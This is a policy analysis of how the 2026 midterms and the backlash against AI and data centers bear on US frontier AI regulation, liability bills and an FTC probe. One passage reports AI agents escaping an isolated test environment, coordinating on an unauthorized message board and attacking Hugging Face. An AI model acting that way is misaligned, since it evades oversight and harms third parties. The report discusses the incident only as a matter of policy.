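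Public First exists because its donors think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Yet Curi reports that its television and digital ads, like Leading the Future's, largely avoided AI. The two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, mostly on ads about other subjects. Campaign advertisers usually want to win first, so their choice of subjects suggests they didn't expect warnings about bioweapons or rogue AI to move many votes.

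Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did talk about AI. Guardrails Alliance ran ads in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California about candidates' positions on AI. Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' AI records in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Gage describes their argument as one about who controls AI, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". This message appeals to distrust of rich companies, which could build support for frontier rules without relying on fear of a catastrophe.

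A member of Congress who wins with Public First's help may still support a frontier law out of conviction or gratitude. But if the ads were about other subjects, that support comes from donors influencing who sits in Congress, not from voters demanding the law. Public First's opponents use a similar method.

### How the Democratic wave hides AI's effect

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won the Senate, with victories in states as conservative as Texas and South Carolina. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) both credit anger over data centers with helping them. But Democrats had other advantages. Most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by President Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). CBS News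 (2026) reports that the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 now hurt his party.

Climate Power, an environmental group, released a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue except immigration (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues*, 2026). Someone who has given up on Republicans will probably tell a pollster that Democrats are better on data centers too.

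CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) argues that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. If opponents in each party had voted like the rest of their party, about 59% would still have chosen Democrats. Among Republicans, 62% opposed a local data center, but only 6% voted for a Democrat for the House.

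Public First backed candidates from both parties, so its record offers a rough way to separate the effect of money from the effect of party. The four Democrats in Gage's account all won: Wiener, Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The network's success depended almost entirely on the candidate's party. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, so that result also followed the Democratic wave and not a side in the AI debate.

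Data centers could still have decided a close race. With nearly all the votes counted in Ohio, Brown led Husted by about 223,000, so data centers changed the winner if they led about one voter in 40 to switch from Husted to Brown. Nationally, 3% of voters called data centers their most important issue. The same share in Ohio would be enough, but only if most of those voters would otherwise have voted for Husted. In the Texas Senate race, which Democrats won by 12 points, about one voter in 16 would have had to switch. Comparing the swing in otherwise similar districts with and without a disputed data center would give a better estimate of the effect.

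### Changing who governs

A grievance can change policy without changing anyone's opinion of frontier regulation. A voter angry about electricity bills might help elect a Democrat who promises to stop a data center, and that Democrat might then vote for safety testing because the party supports it. The resulting law could be the same as one produced by spillover, but this isn't spillover, because the voter doesn't support frontier rules any more than before and may never have heard of safety testing.

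Democrats who took a hard line on data centers in their platforms won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all states with heavy data center construction. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that data centers weren't on most ballots. All three Democrats may have won in the Democratic wave even without the issue, but they take office having campaigned on it.

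Incumbents can also change position before voters remove them. Mamo noted that Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost, so the shift didn't determine the outcome, but both evidently thought the issue worth responding to.

The most direct effect is on construction. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity. A slowdown on that scale, whatever its cause, might delay some frontier models by limiting computing power, but it would not require anyone to test them.

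### The odds of a federal frontier law

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but thinks the result made a strong frontier law much more likely. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is tougher than the FRONTIER Act and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Democrats have called AI a priority, some mentioned it in their victory speeches, and they have less need to compromise. The defeats of industry-backed candidates may also make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money.

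The election results improve the chances of regulation, but Democrats would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if Democrats end up with 56 seats, as Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, they would need four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, even with 261 House seats, Hashim's upper limit, at least 29 Republican representatives. Hashim suggests that Trump might sign because he hates losing and may replace the advisers behind the defeat. That is possible, but it is the most speculative part of the forecast, since Trump still opposed regulation in September.

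Others see less of a mandate. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner and Huddleston, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, separates AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions and from the election's effect on policy. This makes it harder to present landslide votes against data centers as support for frontier AI regulation. Lundry more bluntly calls the midterms an affordability election rather than an AI election. Mamo, though he works for Democrats, was wary of turning local opposition into national policy because some places want the investment.

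The skeptics are probably right about what voters meant, but Hashim could still be right about what Congress will do. Edwards-Levy (2026) reports in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* that the winning coalition opposed Trump but disagreed about which issues mattered most. That gives the new majority considerable freedom on AI, which few voters rank first. Members could pass a frontier law that safety advocates have already drafted, or they could start with electricity prices, which more of their voters complained about, and leave frontier models for later. Hashim thinks the new Congress might also consider a moratorium on data centers, which would compete with a frontier bill for hearings and floor time.

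## What each group wants, and whether the demands fit together

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 after promising to stand up to AI companies, but they haven't agreed on how. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society said that progressives, centrists and conservatives would propose different laws and all claim to be "sticking it to big tech". Advocacy groups, companies and members of Congress have already published many of their demands. Comparing these demands gives some idea of how many could fit in one bill and how many would do anything about catastrophic risk.

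### What the main camps ask for

AI safety groups want binding rules for frontier developers but disagree about how strict the rules should be. The Secure AI Project helped shape the Illinois law, which relies on safety plans and audits. David Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, wants an indefinite international moratorium on AI development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Few ambitious politicians go that far. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that only one of nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates gave a direct answer when asked whether they backed Sanders' call to stop building machines humans can't control.

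AI ethics groups concentrate on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They typically ask companies to test AI systems for bias, let people challenge automated decisions and disclose how they build the systems. Gage credits these groups with influence but found no campaign spending by them.

Economic populists object mainly to who controls AI and who profits from it. Gyauch-Lewis and Moran (2025), in *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry*, cite a Quinnipiac poll in which households earning over $200,000 said by three to one that they expected AI to do them more good than harm, while people earning under $50,000 expected more harm by two to one. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, according to Axios. The super PAC Tomorrow Together campaigned for limits on AI and data centers, and is now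 spending $1.1 million on research into voters' concerns. One of its officers told ABC News (*Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026) that the group wanted to be ready for "more and worse AI incidents", so its interests extend beyond power bills.

Conservative populists share the hostility to large technology companies but often have different complaints. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft framework would require audits to prevent AI systems from discriminating by political affiliation, PYMNTS reports. It would also end Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Senator Josh Hawley wants to hold companies responsible for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

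The industry is divided too. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Anthropic has proposed its own frontier AI law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only to risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Molly White, a critic of the industry, told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

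### Five grievances and their usual remedies

| Grievance | Usual remedy | Who would have to comply | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power bills and land | Grid charges, taxes or a construction moratorium | Data center owners, and sometimes AI companies | A national moratorium could slow development |
| Jobs | Retraining, sometimes with a tax to pay for it | Mostly government | Little or none |
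| Children's use of chatbots | Age limits, crisis procedures and limits on companion chatbots | Companies that run chatbots, including some frontier developers | Binds some developers but leaves catastrophic risk untouched |
| Deepfakes and creative work | Consent for digital replicas, and disclosure of training data | People who make replicas, platforms and some developers | Could raise the cost of training |
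| Automated decisions | Notice, human review and tests for discrimination | Mostly employers, insurers and agencies | Little or none |

A company that pays for its grid connection can keep building whatever models it likes. A national moratorium on data centers would eventually limit the computing power available for training, but companies could still use the centers they already have. Newton (2026) adds in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that AI companies could move construction to other states or countries, or even into space.

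On jobs, Senator Mark Kelly said "the biggest thing" was a plan for retraining people, so that ten million of them don't lose work to AI without a good option, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025). Retraining programs are designed on the assumption that AI will keep improving. If a tax on AI profits paid for them, their budgets would grow with the industry, and the people who depended on them would have a reason to oppose a pause.

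Rules on children's chatbots come closer to frontier regulation because they sometimes apply to the same companies. But a frontier developer could comply with an age limit by keeping minors off its chatbot, without changing the underlying model. California's vetoed AB 1064 would have gone further by making companies consider foreseeable harm before offering companion chatbots to minors. Staff who learn to assess the risk of self-harm might find it easier to assess the risk of biological weapons, but they would need entirely different tests.

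For performers, the main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) explains that the bill would give people the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or likeness, with liability for some unauthorized uses. Writers and artists also want control over the use of their work in training. Winning that control could make frontier models more expensive to train, but a developer that paid writers and artists for their work could still produce a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

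Rules on automated decisions mostly apply to whoever makes the decision. Colorado legislators passed the best-known American example in 2024, which included duties to tell people about important automated decisions and let them appeal. The software used to reject a job application may be decades behind frontier AI. Blackburn's audits for political bias would apply to the developers of large models, but they would not check whether a model could escape human control.

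None of these remedies would require a developer to test for catastrophic risk, but most could still pass alongside a frontier law because they rarely contradict one. The conflicts are more often about ultimate aims. Jackson (2026) reports in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* that some participants at a conference for organizers in April argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control. A publicly owned model could be just as dangerous as OpenAI's, so a change of ownership wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to stop development.

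Liability has the widest appeal. A parent, an actor and a company hacked by an AI agent could all benefit from a rule that made developers pay for preventable harm. It has also drawn support from both parties. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Liability protects less well against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth and people couldn't sue if they had lost control of civilization. Testing before release addresses those cases better.

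### Krueger's case for a pause

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that voters objected to more than power bills and want a pause on AI development itself. Krueger cites polls in which people of both parties favor a pause. Krueger also cites support for American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, including from 70% of Democrats. Some incoming leaders agree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants the Democrats' first-day agenda to include a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

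The polls show some support for a pause, but they are weak evidence for Krueger's reading of the election. When Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as an alternative, more people chose it than a halt, and some opponents of local data centers don't favor a pause. Money was the main concern of voters who turned down a data center, and they weren't voting on AI development.

Krueger's policy doesn't depend on that reading, though. Krueger and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired" pause. Current AI chips can both train models and run them. Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. Governments would also locate and control existing chips. A country that stole or smuggled the new chips couldn't use them to train a more advanced model, so the pause would require less trust between rivals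 than a promise to stop.

This would limit frontier AI more directly than a moratorium on buildings. The researchers estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. That would leave up to 10,000 of every ten million chips ungoverned, enough for a substantial cluster but one far smaller than those the leading companies use. The harder problems are political. Governments would have to agree on which models to approve, and the few companies able to make advanced chips would have to redesign their most profitable products.

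The plan would also do little for people who live near data centers. Krueger says it could work without wrecking the US economy, in part because companies could keep running approved models. Those models would still use electricity and water, and replacing the old chips might mean years of further construction. Someone who voted against a data center because of its power use could reasonably oppose the hardwired pause too.

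### What happened with social media

Newton accepts that voters gave Democrats a mandate against several things, including data centers and billionaires buying elections, but thinks there is no agreed goal. For comparison, Newton says Congress spent about four years after 2018 being "performatively furious" at social media companies. Mark Zuckerberg testified, the whistleblower Frances Haugen supplied tens of thousands of pages of internal Meta documents, and antitrust investigators wrote a 450-page report. Congress then banned TikTok, but nobody enforced the ban. It did not pass a comprehensive privacy law or change Section 230, and the Kids Online Safety Act has been pending for four years.

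Newton blames this partly on the word "safe". Some members of Congress wanted fewer notifications for teenagers, while others worried about bullying, scams, propaganda or the power to suspend a president's account. These problems needed different solutions, but Congress treated "regulating social media" as one subject, and members used hearings on one problem to ask about all the others. AI regulation could fail in the same way. Senator Ed Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* cites polls showing broad unease about AI and concludes that Congress must regulate it now, but the polls don't show which problem to regulate first.

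The comparison with social media is strongest for the backlash as a whole. Supporters of frontier regulation have a narrower goal than social media's critics had, and they have three state laws to copy, but they still have to get Congress to spend time on the issue. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told Hendrix that the opening for regulation after ChatGPT's release lasted about six months. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, discloses the connection.

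Courts eventually did some of what Congress had not. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico accepted that addictive design could cause harm, and state attorneys general won a settlement from Meta worth roughly $17 billion, with time limits and notification curfews for some teenagers. These outcomes are encouraging for people who want to rely on existing law. But they took years and came after teenagers had been harmed. For a danger like an engineered pathogen, a verdict after the harm would be too late. Newton argues that AI is developing too quickly for another decade of debate.

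### Does talk of catastrophe get in the way?

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, make the opposite complaint, that politicians are paying too much attention to catastrophe. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* followed a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at Anthropic, that AI "could kill us" before the decade was over. It argues that mass panic is the worst setting for making policy and that Democrats should use existing laws instead.

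They also see a financial motive behind the companies' warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums, and a slowdown could ease the financial pressure on them. Dario Amodei wanted the leading companies to coordinate that slowdown, and there were signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up an organization to regulate themselves. Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization". In their view, the industry's fear of catastrophe could become an excuse to weaken antitrust law, which already protects the public and exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less.

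AI ethics researchers made a similar charge in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential 2021 critique of large language models, replied within days. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and overlooked present ones, such as exploited workers, the taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Some critics took this as a sign that companies would rather discuss future disasters than face rules on the products they were already selling.

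Safety advocates could point out that the open letter had raised propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so it had not ignored present harms. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi later found little sign that warnings of extinction distracted the public from those harms. The two sides' demands also overlapped, since Gebru and the other researchers wanted companies to document their training data and models, a duty that would fall on frontier developers too.

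In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it involved the loss of control that the 2023 critics had considered speculative.

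The attack also showed why it is difficult to rely on existing laws. Most computer crimes require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hawley and Murphy's bill tries to settle who is responsible in such cases. The Prospect's point about cartels is stronger. A law that applied the same limits to every company would slow them down without letting them negotiate the slowdown among themselves, which should appeal to both antitrust campaigners and safety advocates.

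### The FTC's probe of OpenAI and Anthropic

The best current test of existing law is an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Walker (2026) reported it on September 30 in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. An FTC spokesperson soon confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking into potential risks to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

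Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, on October 14. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays details from Curi's unnamed source. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to use its legal powers to question top executives and to send demands to outside AI organizations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) connects the demands to growing public concern about frontier models.

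Federal law lets the FTC act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew.

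This approach could apply to frontier developers without any new law. In past data security cases, companies settled with the FTC by agreeing to run a security program and pay for outside assessments every two years, often for 20 years. A similar settlement with OpenAI would require assessments much like the audits in the Illinois law. Frontier laws could also help the FTC, because a company that published the safety framework SB 53 requires and secretly ignored it might be deceiving its customers.

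But consumer law was written for other problems. A company that makes no promises about safety is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and it usually steps in after a product has reached the public. Some of the worst dangers could come from models that companies use only internally, where there are no customers to mislead. The agency's priorities also change with its leadership, and the current investigation is happening under a president who opposes new AI regulation.

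The case is also a weak example of spillover. Incidents involving frontier AI prompted the scrutiny, so everyday distrust of chatbots or data centers may have had little to do with it. But it does suggest that institutions set up to handle ordinary consumer complaints can take up frontier safety when something goes wrong.

Politicians can also use a frontier incident to promote rules for everyday products. On the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which deals with consumers' AI agents, and cited the attack as a reason to act. Warner had released a draft three weeks earlier, so the attack didn't inspire the bill.

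### Trahan's agenda for 2027

Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has tried to combine several of these demands. She wrote in December that people expected Congress "to do more than merely prevent an AI-induced disaster", and that they also wanted to know who would be responsible if an AI agent hurt them and whether they would still have a job in five years.

Trahan's first priority is catastrophic risk. The updated FRONTIER Act would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model if its developer had failed to adequately reduce catastrophic risk. It could use this power earlier than under the July version, which required an imminent risk. She also wants the law to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable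 successors.

In October, she released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A third party could be a company like Hugging Face, which never agreed to use the agents that attacked it.

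Trahan draws her argument about jobs from her own district. In an opinion article, she compared the threat from AI to the loss of manufacturing in the Merrimack Valley, where she said workers had needed Congress to act years earlier. Her agenda therefore gives people with an everyday grievance a reason to support the same politician as people worried about catastrophe, without either group having to adopt the other's concerns.

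The best argument for such a package is that it can win votes a frontier bill alone would not. Unions have more reason to campaign for a package that protects workers, and Hawley's interest in liability suggests a few Republicans could support that part. Mollenkamp reports in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that public worry about jobs, communities and the environment has encouraged both bipartisan compromises and more sweeping proposals, some of which might attract Republicans. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Hendrix that voters felt disempowered and wanted concrete action. A bill with effects they could notice might hold their attention longer than one about safety frameworks.

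Trahan has already seen the risks of a large bill. Her June draft with Jay Obernolte, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had separate parts on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation (Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors argued that only a law written by both parties would last. But the Washington Examiner reported that the draft soon drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Its workforce provisions didn't win over organized labor.

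Much of the criticism was about preemption. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Progressives in Massachusetts also objected, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The consumer group Public Knowledge later called the narrower FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, an assessment Trahan publicized. That bill covered fewer subjects and preempted fewer state laws, so we can't be sure which change helped more, but the objections suggest it was the reduced preemption.

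A broader package would also attract new opponents. As the fight over SB 1047 showed, companies that would tolerate audits might oppose a package that also made them easier to sue. The industry's money is another reason for politicians to be cautious. Before the midterms, party strategists advised Democrats not to antagonize industry groups with more than $300 million to spend, according to a Financial Times report that Futurism (2026) summarizes.

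Every additional provision is also something that leaders can trade away. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Frontier safety advocates might accept that bargain, while parents' groups and unions could lose state protections they cared about more. In a package that included jobs, safety advocates could lose instead, because Congress might keep money for retraining, which is easy to explain to voters, and drop the power to pause a model.

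Separate bills would avoid some of this. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risk on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act. Trahan's liability draft is likewise separate from the FRONTIER Act, so each could pass with a different majority. But a union or a parents' group could then get the bill it wanted and stop campaigning for the others. Liability is probably the easiest part to combine with frontier rules, because an incident like the Hugging Face attack gives the victim a reason to sue and the government a reason to inspect the model. Help for displaced workers has no such connection to frontier rules, so combining the two would depend on safety advocates and unions each keeping their side of a deal.
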